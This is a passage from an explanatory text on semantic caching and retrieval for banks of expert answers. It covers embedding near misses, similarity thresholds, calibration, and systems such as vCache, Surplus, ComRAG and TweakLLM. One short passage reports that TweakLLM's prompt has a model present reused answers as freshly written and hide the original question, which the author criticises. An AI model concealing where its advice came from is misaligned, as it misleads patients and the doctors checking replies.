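Two questions can also use the same words but attach a condition to different things, as in "drops for the left eye after surgery on the right" and "drops for the right eye after surgery on the left". *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) includes such changes, along with changes of order and negation, among the edits that a system must reject when two texts must mean the same thing.

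### Same subject, different purpose

Two questions can share a subject but differ in what the person wants to know. A patient who asks "Can I wash my hair three days after surgery?" wants to know whether it's allowed, and the answer might be to wait another week. A patient who asks "What happens if I wash my hair three days after surgery?" wants to know the consequences, perhaps because she has already done it. If so, she needs to know which symptoms mean she should see a doctor, and telling her to wait won't help.

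Yoo (2026), in *Topic Is Not Agenda*, measured a comparable gap between subject and purpose in scientific papers. Yoo linked 3.58 million papers by citations and shared references, then grouped them into about 73,000 sub-fields and divided those into about 329,000 research agendas. Four embedding models then found the nearest neighbours of 1.6 million of the papers within each of eight scientific domains. Depending on the model, 45 to 52 percent of a paper's ten nearest neighbours came from its sub-field, but only 15 to 21 percent shared its agenda.

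One paper used ultraviolet light to study a class of young stars. All ten of its neighbours were about the same class of star, but nine belonged to other research programmes, which used X-rays, infrared light or other methods. Biomedicine had the lowest agreement on agenda, at 8 to 12 percent. Yoo suggests that biomedical papers use the same general words, such as "inhibitor" and "receptor", for quite different mechanisms, so papers on two different drugs can look almost identical. The same problem could arise in a hospital's bank with questions about two different eye drops.

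The figures of 15 to 21 percent understate how well the models do. Agendas with more than one paper had 19 on average, and the search covered fewer than half of the papers in the citation graph, so for many papers it can't have included ten others on the same agenda. A fairer test is whether the single nearest neighbour shared the paper's agenda, which it did 36 to 44 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.05 percent for two random papers in the same domain. The embeddings clearly carry information about purpose, but too little to rely on when only one entry fits. Citation groups are a stand-in for purpose, and papers are much longer than patients' questions, so the result supports the general pattern but doesn't establish a particular error rate for banks.

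### Facts that neither question states

Two patients type "Can I wash my hair yet?" on the third day after surgery. One had a stitch and the other didn't, so they may need different answers. But their messages are identical, so any embedding model given only those messages will produce identical embeddings, with a cosine similarity of exactly 1.

The other failures, such as a blurred "before", lower I(Y; Z), the information in the embeddings. An unmentioned stitch also lowers I(Y; X), the information in the text itself, so even an eye surgeon reading both messages and the stored answer would have to guess. The only remedy is to add the fact to the text, for instance by recording it in the entry and copying it from the patient's file into the new question. The fact then becomes a qualifying condition, which an embedding may still blur but a person or a language model reading the text can see.

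### Limits in the geometry of embeddings

Researchers have also looked for limits that come from the mathematics of embeddings rather than from particular wordings. These results apply less to a bank of expert answers than you would expect from the papers' titles, although people often cite them as reasons to distrust similarity search.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear recommendation models, which learn an embedding for each user and each item so that their dot products predict which items a user will choose. Suppose two films have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (2, 1). The user's dot products with the films are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we multiply the first number of each film's embedding by 3 and divide the user's first number by 3, the dot products and therefore the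 predictions stay the same, but the cosine between the films becomes 0.8.

One common way of training these models leaves that scaling undetermined, so the cosines are arbitrary. Steck and colleagues could choose a scaling that made the cosine between any two different items zero. Another common method, which penalises large user and item embeddings separately, fixes the scaling and gives unique cosines. The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks but don't demonstrate them.

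Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but disputes how widely it applies. Scaling every embedding to length 1 before computing the training loss prevents the arbitrary rescaling. Contrastive training on cosine similarity, the usual method for text embeddings, does this. Bouhsine concedes that scaling the embeddings only after training doesn't fix the problem. A bank's owner should therefore check that the model was trained with the same measure the search uses. Near misses can still occur when the measures match, because a uniquely determined cosine can be higher for the wrong question.

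Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked which sets of texts a search can return together. Suppose a collection has n texts with embeddings of d numbers, all scaled to length 1. For every possible set of k texts, there must be some question that scores all k of them above all the others, by a gap of at least 2γ. Then

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

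where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k texts. The proof is a packing argument. Each set needs its own question embedding, and the required gap forces any two of these to lie at least 2γ apart. One can therefore draw a ball of radius γ around each without any overlap. All the balls fit inside one larger ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

Common embedding models easily meet the bound for most banks. With 10,000 entries, three returned at a time and a gap of 0.2, the bound is only 11 numbers per embedding, and these models use several hundred or more. If a search must be able to return any combination of 1,000 entries from the same bank, the bound rises to 1,354. Real requirements are higher than the bound. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the test, with no language involved, pairs from 100 texts needed more than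 18 numbers, while the bound was 4. Extrapolating from such experiments, they estimate that 1,024 numbers would be enough for every pair from about four million texts.

A test called LIMIT has 50,000 short texts about what people like and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?". Each question has two right texts, both from the same group of 46, and nearly every possible pair in that group answers some question. The leading embedding models struggled to include even 20 percent of the right texts in their top 100 results. When the search was limited to the 46 texts, the best model's top two results still included fewer than 60 percent of the right ones.

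The dimension bound doesn't explain these striking failures on a simple task. Directly adjusted embeddings solved the 46-text version with 12 numbers each, while the tested models' full-size embeddings had at least 1,024. Weller and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have other weaknesses. BM25, the keyword method, scored almost perfectly on the full test, but its score on the small version fell by 89 percent when the researchers replaced the liked items with synonyms. For a bank, LIMIT is most relevant when a reply has to combine entries that no earlier question brought together, such as advice on diabetes and advice on steroid drops. The theorem has little relevance when one entry holds the whole answer.

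People sometimes blame bad matches on another effect of high dimension. Lopez Fune shows that if the m numbers in each of two random vectors are independent and average zero, the vectors' dot product typically has a size proportional to √m, while the product of their lengths grows in proportion to m. Their cosine is therefore typically around 1/√m, or about 0.03 for 1,024 numbers. The spread of distances between such vectors, relative to their average, also shrinks as 1/√m, so the nearest and farthest points become harder to tell apart.

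Concentration makes unrelated entries look alike, which does little harm. Texts aren't random vectors, and when unrelated texts would score about 0.03, a score of 0.91 or 0.97 clearly shows that two questions are related. The difficulty is choosing between two closely related entries in the bank. How well a model does this depends on what it learned to separate in training.

### How much better models help

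If training causes much of the blurring, better training should reduce it, and it does to some extent.

| Change | What the test measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models built on large language models instead of older text encoders (Deng and colleagues) | Right number chosen, where chance is 50% | 51% | 56% |
| Qwen3 embedding model with 8 billion parameters instead of 0.6 billion (Yoo) | Ten nearest neighbours that share an agenda | 17.8% | 21.1% |
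| Training on questions like those in LIMIT (Weller and colleagues) | Right texts in the top ten | near 0% | up to 2.8% |

Some gains were larger than the averages suggest. NV-Embed-v2, one of the models that Deng and colleagues tested, chose correctly 74 percent of the time on numbers such as 0.8, but only 49 percent of the time on four-digit numbers. Instruction-tuned models, which learn from examples that state the task in words, also did comparatively well. One of them scored highest on two of *ALEE*'s three datasets, and another did better than most on LIMIT.

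Fine-tuning on a bank's own subject can greatly improve retrieval of the right entry, as Banerjee and colleagues showed with the COVID-19 bank, but it doesn't reliably teach fine distinctions. Fin-E5, a model specialised for finance, chose the right whole number in 51.7 percent of Deng and colleagues' finance questions, slightly below the average for all 13 models. SPECTER2, which was trained on pairs of papers that cite each other, was the weakest of Yoo's four models at matching agendas. Both results fit the idea that a model learns only the distinctions it needs for its training examples.

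Developers can supply those examples. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, generated training data balanced across types of negation. Models trained on it learned faster on NevIR, a benchmark where a model must rank two texts correctly for both of two related queries, so guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time. But *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* found that models trained to notice such differences became worse at general retrieval. A hospital that trains its model to distinguish "before" from "after" should check that the model still matches "head bath" with "wash my hair".

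Multi-vector models embed several pieces of each text and match the pieces, rather than representing a whole question with one embedding. In *MVR-cache*, Noshad, Zheng and Wu (2026) trained a small model to choose where to split the text. For each piece of the new question, their system finds the most similar piece of the stored question, then averages the similarity scores. It repeats this for each piece of the stored question and averages the two results.

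The second direction, from the stored question to the new one, catches a condition that appears only in the stored question. Suppose the new question is "When can I shampoo my hair?" and the stored one is "When can I wash my hair? I had a stitch." The new question has only one piece, which closely matches the stored question's first piece and scores 0.95 (the similarity scores here are invented). In the second direction, the stored question's first piece also scores 0.95, but the piece about the stitch has no good match and scores 0.20, so the average is 0.575. Averaging the two directions gives about 0.76, low enough for a strict threshold to reject. If the expert had not recorded the stitch, the combined score would have been 0.95.

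Across their benchmarks, Noshad and colleagues' method increased the share of questions the cache could answer by up to 37 percent over the best earlier method, at the same guaranteed limit on errors. On LIMIT, a multi-vector model did much better than the single-embedding models but was still far from solving it.

The largest improvement came from dropping separate embeddings. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, the 46 texts and all 1,000 questions at once, it answered every question correctly. A reranker also reads both texts together, so it can compare "before" with "after" directly. But as Shah and colleagues explain, it can't do any of that work in advance, so in a large bank it can only check a short list already retrieved using embeddings.

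## Deciding whether the best match is good enough

A reranker can distinguish "before" from "after", but it only produces scores, so the system still has to decide whether the highest score is good enough. Most systems compare it with a fixed threshold.

### One threshold and two errors

Lowering the threshold lets in more valid answers and more false hits. Raising it removes false hits and adds false misses. Where to set it depends on what each error costs. Let F be the cost of a false hit, M the cost of a false miss, and p the probability that the best match is valid. Accepting the match costs (1 − p)F on average and rejecting it costs pM, so the system should accept when

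p > F / (F + M)

A hospital that considers a wrong instruction 19 times as bad as an unnecessary call to a nurse should accept a match only if p, the probability that its answer is correct, is above 0.95. But the system computes only similarity, and the formula doesn't specify which similarity corresponds to a p of 0.95.

Cheema, Aamir and colleagues (2025), in *TweakLLM*, measured the trade-off between precision and recall before building a system that rewrites old answers to suit new questions. They used more than 400,000 pairs of Quora questions that people had marked as duplicates or not. They stored one question from each pair and searched with the other, using MiniLM, a small embedding model, to find candidates and a reranker to choose among them. Precision is the share of accepted matches that people had marked as duplicates, and recall is the share of duplicates that the system accepted.

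At a threshold of 0.70, precision was about 0.9, so roughly one accepted match in ten was a false hit. At 0.97, precision rose to 0.97 with one of the two rerankers Cheema and colleagues tried, but recall fell to about 0.2. If 1,000 new questions each had a duplicate in the store, the system would find about 200 of the duplicates and make about six false hits. Cheema and colleagues consider even that error rate too high for a working product. They also expect recall to be lower in ordinary use, because the Quora collection has unusually many near-duplicates. Precision could be higher or lower, because the pairs marked as different are also unusually similar.

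### The same number in another model

Developers often take a similarity threshold such as 0.7 or 0.8 from a tutorial or an earlier project. This is risky because similarity scores fall in different ranges for different embedding models.

Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, found an extreme case of a threshold set too low while testing rules for deleting old entries from a full cache. They ran two embedding models on three collections of 100,000 questions or prompts each. With MiniLM, they accepted matches at a cosine of 0.55 or more. That was almost exactly the median similarity between a question and its nearest neighbour, 0.553, while two random questions scored about 0 on average. With gte-base, two random questions scored between 0.69 and 0.76 on average, depending on the collection, so a threshold of 0.55 was lower than the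 typical score of two unrelated questions. When they kept that threshold, the cache accepted a match for every question in all three collections, and an operator watching only the hit rate would have seen 100 percent.

gte-base is a sound ranking model. Its embeddings occupy a narrow region of the space, so all its cosine similarities are high, but related questions can still score higher than unrelated ones.

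Kulkarni and colleagues then converted the threshold by finding where 0.55 ranked among MiniLM's similarities and taking the gte-base score at the same position, 0.85. This made the experiment usable again, though the two models' hit rates still differed. With the same cache size and deletion rule, the hit rate on chatbot prompts was 57 percent with MiniLM and 76 percent with gte-base. On Quora questions, it was 60 percent with MiniLM and 55 percent with gte-base.

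A translated threshold is also no better than the original, which was poor. Kulkarni and colleagues gave a language model the old and new questions from a sample of MiniLM's matches and asked whether a complete, correct answer to the old one would also be complete and correct for the new one. The model's answer was yes for only 2.1 to 3.9 percent of the matches among chatbot prompts and Quora questions.

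This is far below the precision of 0.9 that Cheema and colleagues found using the same embedding model, also on Quora questions. They used a higher threshold and a reranker, and they scored pairs that people had already labelled. Kulkarni and colleagues scored whatever the search returned, which was often just the nearest of many questions that didn't fit. Their judge was a small model with strict instructions, and nobody compared its judgments with human ones, so the true share of valid matches may well be higher than 4 percent. A precision figure means little without knowing how the researchers chose and judged the pairs.

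Raising the threshold would have had limited benefit. The judge accepted only 8.9 percent of the most similar tenth of matches between chatbot prompts, which had a typical cosine of about 0.95. Many of these prompts shared a long block of standard instructions and differed only in the text inserted into it. A bank that collects questions through a web form could have the same problem if the system embeds the form's fixed wording along with each question.

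### Four experiments with banking questions

In a 2025 article on InfoQ, a news site for software developers, a software team described a similar failure and its attempts to fix it. The team had built a semantic cache for a financial company's FAQ. A customer who wrote "I don't want this card anymore" received instructions for closing an investment account. Someone looking for a cash machine was told how to check a loan balance.

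The team took 100 FAQs from banks' websites and made ten variations of each, which gave 1,000 test queries. For a question about cancelling a payment made through Zelle, an American payment service, the variations included a formal version, a misspelled one and just "cancel zelle?". The team also wrote three near misses or other distracting questions for each FAQ, such as how to reverse a completed wire transfer. It then tested seven embedding models in four experiments, each of which added a change to the previous one. The table gives false hits as a percentage of all 1,000 queries.

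| Experiment | Range over seven models | MiniLM | instructor-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache empty at the start, threshold 0.7 | 19.3–99.0 | 19.3 | 99.0 |
| Threshold tuned for each model, from 0.7 to 0.93 | 13.4–27.2 | 19.3 | 14.1 |
| Cache preloaded with the 100 FAQs and 300 distracting questions | 5.8–18.3 | 9.4 | 5.8 |
| Very short, vague and misspelt queries kept out of the cache | 3.8–9.2 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

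The detailed figures suggest that the 99 percent resulted from a threshold on the wrong scale rather than a bad model. With instructor-large, only one of the 1,000 queries had no match, and it must have been the first, when the cache was still empty. The cache then returned the answer to that query for the other 999. This answer was right for nine of them, which is the number of remaining variations of the same FAQ. The figures for e5-large-v2 were identical. For both models, a threshold of 0.7 was evidently below the similarity of almost any two banking questions, as 0.55 was for gte-base.

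The contents of the cache seem to matter more than the threshold once the threshold is in the right range for the model. The team concludes more broadly that the contents matter more than the threshold or the choice of model, but its own results only partly support this. For instructor-large, which ended up as the best model, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.93 accounted for 85 of the 95 percentage points by which false hits fell. For MiniLM, tuning left the threshold at 0.7, and changing the contents produced the whole drop in false hits from 19.3 to 4.7 percent.

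These percentages also understate the risk to a customer who receives an old answer, because they count errors as a share of all queries rather than of matches. In the first experiment, MiniLM found a match for 60.8 percent of the queries and a wrong answer for 19.3 percent, so about 32 percent of its matches were wrong. The final 3.8 percent for instructor-large is equivalent to 4.9 percent of its matches.

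More importantly, the preloaded cache held the right answer to every test query, so these runs can't show how often the system would give a wrong answer to a question the bank doesn't cover. In the first two experiments the cache started empty, so at least the first query about each FAQ had no valid entry to match. That probably explains part of their higher error rates.

It also means that every rejection in the preloaded runs counts as a false miss, including the 22.4 percent of queries that instructor-large rejected in the last experiment. Some of those rejections were surely sensible. One of the ten variations of the Zelle question is "I need to stop something I did", which no adviser could answer without asking what the customer had done.

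### Reading a similarity as a probability

According to the team's article, the system sent the customer with the unwanted card to the wrong page with "88.7% confidence". That number was a cosine similarity of 0.887, which does not mean that the match had an 88.7 percent chance of being right.

A score is calibrated if it equals the probability that a match is valid, so that 90 percent of the matches with a score of 0.9 are valid. Developers can calibrate similarities by collecting matches that people have labelled valid or invalid and fitting a curve that converts each similarity into the share of valid matches at that level. A hospital whose rule is to accept only matches with more than a 95 percent chance of being valid could then accept those with calibrated scores above 0.95. If it changed its embedding model, it could fit a new curve and keep the same threshold.

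Calibration doesn't improve the matches, though. In the invented example, the question about washing hair before surgery scored 0.97 against the after-surgery entry, and the valid paraphrase scored 0.91. Any calibration curve that rises with similarity keeps them in that order. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that if the system accepts a fixed share of questions by score, an order-preserving recalibration doesn't change precision. If that share is the top 40 percent, for example, the system accepts the same questions before and after recalibration.

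They therefore judge models by plotting precision against the share of questions accepted, and measuring the area under the curve. The best possible curve depends on how many questions have a valid match at all. Let v be that share and c the share the system accepts. A perfect system accepts all the valid matches first, so its precision is 1 until c reaches v. After that, it can only add wrong matches, and its precision is v/c. The area is

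v + ∫ᵥ¹ (v/c) dc = v(1 − ln v)

In their data v was 0.45, which gives a maximum of about 0.81. For a bank, v is the coverage. If coverage is 45 percent, a system that accepts 60 percent of questions will give a wrong match to at least a quarter of the people it answers, however good its scores are.

Baral and colleagues tested nine embedding models and ten rerankers on 74,265 queries. The embedding models averaged 0.383 on this measure, and the best reached 0.445. No reranker improved on the best embedding model. One reranker scored 0.816 out of 1 on the usual offline test but only 0.290 on this measure. Another, trained by the same method on 38 times as much data, scored 0.748 offline and 0.171 on this measure.

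The two tests disagree because they use different scores. The offline test uses the score that a model gives to a labelled pair of questions. A working cache acts on the highest score among all the candidates, 50 in this study, so one wrong candidate with a high score is enough to cause a false hit. Baral and colleagues use a measure that depends only on the order of scores, so the weak models' underlying fault must be that they rank wrong candidates above right ones, though the paper describes their scores as badly placed relative to the threshold. The measure is somewhat harsh, because it accepts only the one labelled candidate and would count another equally good paraphrase as an error. The owner of a bank should still test a model by running new questions against the whole bank, since a test on separate pairs can favour the wrong model.

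### A separate curve for each stored question

A single calibration curve averages over all entries, but the same similarity can be stronger evidence of a match for some entries than for others. If a bank holds only one question about driving, a similarity of 0.85 to it is good evidence of a match. The same score is much weaker evidence for a question about eye drops that has many neighbours with different answers.

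Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *vCache*, describe a semantic cache that learns a separate curve for each stored question. For a new question with similarity s to its nearest stored question, the probability that the stored answer is correct is

p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. The number t is the similarity at which p is one half, and γ sets how steeply the curve rises. The cache estimates t and γ from earlier questions that had the same nearest neighbour.

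The operator chooses δ, the largest acceptable share of wrong answers. The cache can either reuse the stored answer, which is correct with probability p, or ask the language model for a fresh answer, which counts as correct by definition. If it asks for a fresh answer with probability e, the reply is correct with probability e + (1 − e)p. This must be at least 1 − δ:

e + (1 − e)p ≥ 1 − δ

e(1 − p) ≥ (1 − δ) − p

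e ≥ ((1 − δ) − p) / (1 − p)

The cache computes this minimum, then draws a random number to decide. The table gives the minimum for δ = 0.02, using similarities from an invented curve with t = 0.85 and γ = 40.

| Similarity | Probability p that the stored answer is correct | Minimum probability of a fresh answer | Maximum probability of reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.850 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.905 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
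| 0.937 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.947 or more | 0.98 or more | 0 | 1 |

At p = 0.90, the cache reuses the answer 20 percent of the time and is wrong in 10 percent of those cases, so it reuses a wrong answer 2 percent of the time overall. At p = 0.97, it reuses the answer two-thirds of the time and is wrong in 3 percent of those cases, so the overall rate is also 2 percent.

The limit therefore applies to each question before the random draw, when the person may still get a fresh answer. Once the cache reuses an answer, the chance that it is wrong is 10 percent at p = 0.90 and 50 percent at p = 0.50, though reuse at p = 0.50 is only occasional. That may be acceptable for a web search, but a hospital would want to add a minimum p below which it never reuses an answer.

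Whenever the cache gets a fresh answer, it compares that answer with the stored one, records whether they agree, and refits the curve for that stored question. An entry with few such comparisons has an uncertain curve, so the cache uses a pessimistic estimate of t, which lowers p and sends more questions to the language model.

Schroeder and colleagues compared this rule with others on a collection of up to 60,000 chatbot prompts. Both columns are percentages of all prompts.

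| Rule | Wrong answers | Answers reused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.97 | 5.2 | 67 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.99 | 2.5 | 37 |
| One learned curve for all entries, δ = 2% | 1.3 | 14 |
| A curve for each entry, δ = 2% | 0.5 | 41 |
| A curve for each entry, δ = 5% | 2.0 | 54 |
| A curve for each entry, without the pessimistic estimate | 2.1 | 68 |

With δ at 2 percent, separate curves gave a fifth as many wrong answers as a fixed threshold of 0.99 and reused slightly more answers. The gain came from treating entries separately, since a single learned curve reused only 14 percent. In the last two rows, dropping the pessimistic estimate raised reuse from 54 to 68 percent with almost the same share of errors, but without that estimate nothing guarantees that errors will stay at that level.

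Fixed thresholds also let through more wrong answers as the caches filled up. On web searches, a threshold of 0.99 had produced 1.7 percent wrong answers after 150,000 queries, and the rate was still climbing. A fuller cache has more stored questions similar to a new one, and some of them need different answers. A hospital that sets its threshold when the bank has 500 entries should check it again when the bank has 5,000.

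Separate curves can't solve the hair-washing problem, because each curve still rises with similarity. If patients often ask about washing their hair before surgery as well as after it, the labels for the after-surgery entry will be a mix of right and wrong at high similarities. The fitted curve should then stay low, and the cache would request a fresh answer nearly every time, which is safe but makes the entry almost useless.

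### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds only if new questions are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the sigmoid correctly describes how correctness depends on similarity. Schroeder and colleagues support the sigmoid with plots for the two entries that had the most labels in one of their runs. Both plots look S-shaped, but they are based on only 42 and 33 labels, and no other entry in that run had more than 33.

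A more serious limit is that the cache counts a stored answer as correct if it agrees with the answer the language model would generate now. A wrong answer therefore counts as correct if the model would repeat the mistake.

A test reported in *Many Steps into One* in October 2026 shows how much this can matter. It applied the paper's own version of the method, with a limit on disagreement of between 1 and 5 percent, to five language models of up to 8 billion parameters and difficult factual questions that took several steps to answer. The models were right only 8 to 38 percent of the time when they answered afresh. Because the cache repeated their mistakes, 62 to 92 percent of the reused answers were wrong when measured against reference answers.

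Stronger models would make fewer mistakes, and a bank of expert answers starts from much better material. But a guarantee about truth also requires labels from experts or some other reliable check, and such labels are scarce. When the same researchers used labels based on reference answers, which were available for a random tenth of the queries, the cache reused answers for only 3 percent of queries.

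The shortage is worse because each entry needs its own labels. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, found that vCache never reuses an entry with fewer than four labels. In their tests on three public query collections, 33 to 64 percent of decisions involved such an entry. A hospital with 1,000 entries would need at least 4,000 judgments from doctors before it could use every entry, and entries on rare questions might not be usable for years.

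### Using the whole error budget

Cui and colleagues found that vCache's error rate across the same three collections was only 12 to 55 percent of δ, the allowed share of wrong answers. A rule that chose the best threshold for each entry in hindsight, with every label known, could have reused at least four times as many answers as vCache without exceeding δ.

The shortage of labels is one cause, and another is that vCache applies the limit to each question separately. Suppose δ is 2 percent and two questions arrive, one with a 0.1 percent risk of a wrong answer and one with a 3 percent risk. vCache reuses the answer to the safer question and sends the riskier one for a fresh answer a third of the time. Its average risk is then about 1 percent, half the limit the operator set. If the limit applied to the average across both questions, vCache could reuse both answers, because their average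 risk is 1.55 percent.

Cui and colleagues' own system, Surplus, published in November 2026, pools the budget this way. It also pools labels by grouping stored questions that turned out to share an answer, so a new paraphrase benefits from the labels already collected for the others. It sorts incoming questions by estimated risk and reuses answers for the safest ones first, as far as the budget allows.

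To check its estimates, Surplus sends the language model a random fifth of the questions it was about to answer from the cache. Because it checks one question for every four it answers from the cache, each wrong answer it finds represents about four that reached users. If the estimated errors exceed the budget, the system becomes stricter. An expert bank could use the same check. If doctors reviewed a random fifth of the accepted matches before the replies went out and found 3 wrong in 100, the hospital could expect about 12 wrong among the 400 sent without review.

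On the three collections in random order, Surplus reused 40 percent more answers than vCache. With a budget of 1 percent, switching from vCache to Surplus raised reuse from 16.4 to 25.5 percent of chatbot prompts, but only from 3.5 to 6.9 percent of web searches. Cui and colleagues also tried two streams whose content changed over time. Over all five streams and three budgets, Surplus stayed within the budget in all 15 combinations and vCache in 14. However, vCache reused more answers on a stream sorted by topic with a budget of 1 percent, at 38.9 percent compared with 36.4 percent for Surplus.

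A simpler method, which many developers would consider careful, did much worse on the sorted stream. It labels the first tenth of the questions, picks a threshold that keeps errors within the limit, and never changes it. With a limit of 1 percent, its error rate ended up 11 to 13 times too high because the later topics behaved differently from the early ones. A help desk that tuned its threshold in spring could have the same problem after launching a new product in summer.

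Surplus shares vCache's weakness in what it counts as correct. When Cui and colleagues had a larger, stricter language model judge the matches, both caches reused only about half as many answers under the same nominal budgets. On web searches, human reviewers were stricter than the benchmark labels used in the main experiments. If a hospital took a patient's silence to mean the answer was right, it would meet almost any budget, even though patients might still be acting on wrong answers, such as by washing their hair too soon.

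## What the generator does with a good match and a bad one

When a semantic cache accepts a match, it can only return the old answer word for word. If the bank has a generator, the generator can also adapt the old answer to the new question or treat it as one piece of evidence among several.

### Three uses of a stored answer

*When Patients Cut In* (2026) reproduces some stored answers for cataract patients. One allows them to shower and wash their hair after surgery if they are careful about water in the eyes. Suppose a patient asks whether her daughter may wash her hair for her.

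If the system returns the entry unchanged, she gets the approved wording but has to work out that it covers her daughter's help. If the generator adapts the entry, she might read "Yes, but ask her to keep water out of your eyes." That answers her question better, but nobody has approved it. In the third use, the generator might draw on the entry, the hospital's leaflet and two other entries. It could then supply a condition that the first entry left out, or one that doesn't apply to her.

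The Bangalore chatbot works in the third way. Ramjee and colleagues instruct its generator to answer only from the knowledge base and to prefer the newer material where it conflicts with the original documents.

### How ComRAG chooses among them

ComRAG, Chen and colleagues' system for technical question sites, chooses among three routes based on similarity and answer quality. The table shows the routes with the settings for two of the three test sets. In those two, question-answer pairs with a quality score of at least 0.6 went into the high-quality store, and the rest went into the low-quality store.

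| Highest similarity in the high-quality store | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | Returns the old answer without running the generator |
| From 0.75 to 0.90 | Gives the generator the top-k high-quality pairs and their scores |
| Below 0.75 | Gives the generator product documentation, plus low-quality pairs as examples to avoid |

The system adds its own scored replies to a store. If the new question is almost the same as a stored one, it keeps only the question-reply pair with the higher score, so the stores grow slowly. To save time, it searches only the nearest clusters of stored questions.

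It also adjusts the generator's temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. The temperature is e^(−250g) or 0.7, whichever is higher, where g is the smallest gap between the retrieved pairs' quality scores. A gap of 0.001 gives a temperature of 0.78, and a gap of 0.01 gives the minimum of 0.7. Chen and colleagues reason that close scores mean similar answers, which allow more variety. But two answers with equal scores can contradict each other, and a hospital would be unlikely to want more randomness in that case.

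The invented question about washing hair before surgery scored 0.97 against the after-surgery entry, so ComRAG would return the wrong advice unchanged. The quality score can't prevent this, because it measures how well an old answer fits its original question. The near misses with the highest similarity are therefore the only ones that no language model reads.

Chen and colleagues compared ComRAG with seven other methods on questions from Microsoft's support forum, Stack Overflow questions about the programming language Lisp, and questions a language model wrote from the manual of an Alibaba database. BERT-Score compares the meanings of the words in a reply with those in a reference answer, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words the two texts share. Each cell gives ComRAG's figure, then the best figure among the other methods.

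| Questions | BERT-Score | ROUGE-L | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft forum | 55.5 / 55.8 | 16.7 / 15.7 | 11.6 / 12.7 |
| Stack Overflow | 58.4 / 58.4 | 18.1 / 18.1 | 10.4 / 12.8 |
| Alibaba database | 67.4 / 67.0 | 30.2 / 33.6 | 3.6 / 4.6 |

ComRAG was the fastest every time, but its answers were about as good as the best rival's. The paper's largest gain, 25.9 percent, is on a third measure, the cosine similarity between the reply and the reference answer. That measure barely separates good replies from poor ones. On the Alibaba questions, a model with no retrieval scored 93.5 on it and ComRAG scored 96.0, even though the plain model's ROUGE-L was less than a third of ComRAG's.

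The test also favours reuse. Chen and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each test question several times and spread the versions over ten rounds, so a question in a later round often had a paraphrase already in the store. Time per Stack Overflow question fell from 10.4 to 5.0 seconds by the last round. The scorer graded replies against reference answers, which a live system wouldn't have. None of the measures counts replies that don't fit the question. If someone asked about washing after surgery, advice on washing before it could score quite well because the two share most of their words.

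### Adapting the old answer

TweakLLM, by Cheema and colleagues, adapts every answer it reuses. If the best match has a similarity of at least 0.7, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the new question, the old question and the old answer, and rewrites the old answer. Otherwise GPT-4o, a larger model that costs about 25 times as much per word, writes a new answer. GPT-4o also wrote the stored answers.

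The small model's instructions describe the old answer as high quality and specify a reply that looks freshly written and does not mention the old question. The model may depart from the old answer if the two questions differ significantly. In a hospital, hiding the old question would be a mistake, because neither the patient nor a doctor checking the reply could see that the advice was originally for someone else.

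Cheema and colleagues surveyed university and A-level students about answers to 120 Quora questions, 40 from each of three similarity bands. They kept 175 responses after dropping those completed in under 45 seconds. Each student rated six single answers as satisfactory or not and compared three pairs, without knowing which model had written each answer. Students were about equally satisfied with adapted answers and GPT-4o's fresh ones. In the top band, with similarity from 0.9 to 1, they were satisfied with 82.6 percent of the adapted answers and 77.4 percent of the fresh ones. In the paired comparisons, 213 votes went to GPT-4o and 274 went either to the adapted answer or to a draw. Because that total combines wins with draws, it doesn't show that students preferred the adapted answers.

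A panel of three GPT-4o judges was harsher. It rated GPT-4o's fresh answer as better for 67 percent of the Quora matches with similarities from 0.7 to 0.8, and for 54 percent of those from 0.9 to 1. The judges may favour their own model's writing, but that should affect all bands alike, so the trend is more believable than the percentages themselves. Adaptation seems to work best when the matched question is already very close to the new one.

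Satisfaction is also a weak test of whether an answer is right, since students usually can't check the replies they get. Cheema and colleagues report that small edits can repair a match between "Why is X good?" and "Why is X bad?", but their figures don't separate such pairs from true paraphrases. The study therefore supports adapting good matches but provides little evidence about near misses.

### Where a near miss can lead

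Suppose the patient asks "Can I wash my hair yet?" three days after surgery, and retrieval returns the pre-surgery entry, whose answer is "Yes, wash it the evening before with your usual shampoo." The generator can do four things with that answer.

| Outcome | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Copies the answer | Yes, wash it with your usual shampoo. |
| Blends it with its own knowledge | Yes, with your usual shampoo, but wait until the evening and tilt your head back. |
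| Ignores it and answers from memory | Most people can wash their hair after a day or two if they keep their eyes dry. |
| Abstains | I only have advice on washing before the operation, so please ask the ward. |

The blended reply is the hardest to catch because part of it is sensible and all of it reads like a doctor's advice to this patient.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) measured how often three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) took each of these paths. Each question came with five passages. In one condition, all five were on the subject but none contained the answer. In another, Setiawan replaced the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, such as another singer's name, and the other four passages didn't contain the answer. Setiawan told the models to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information.

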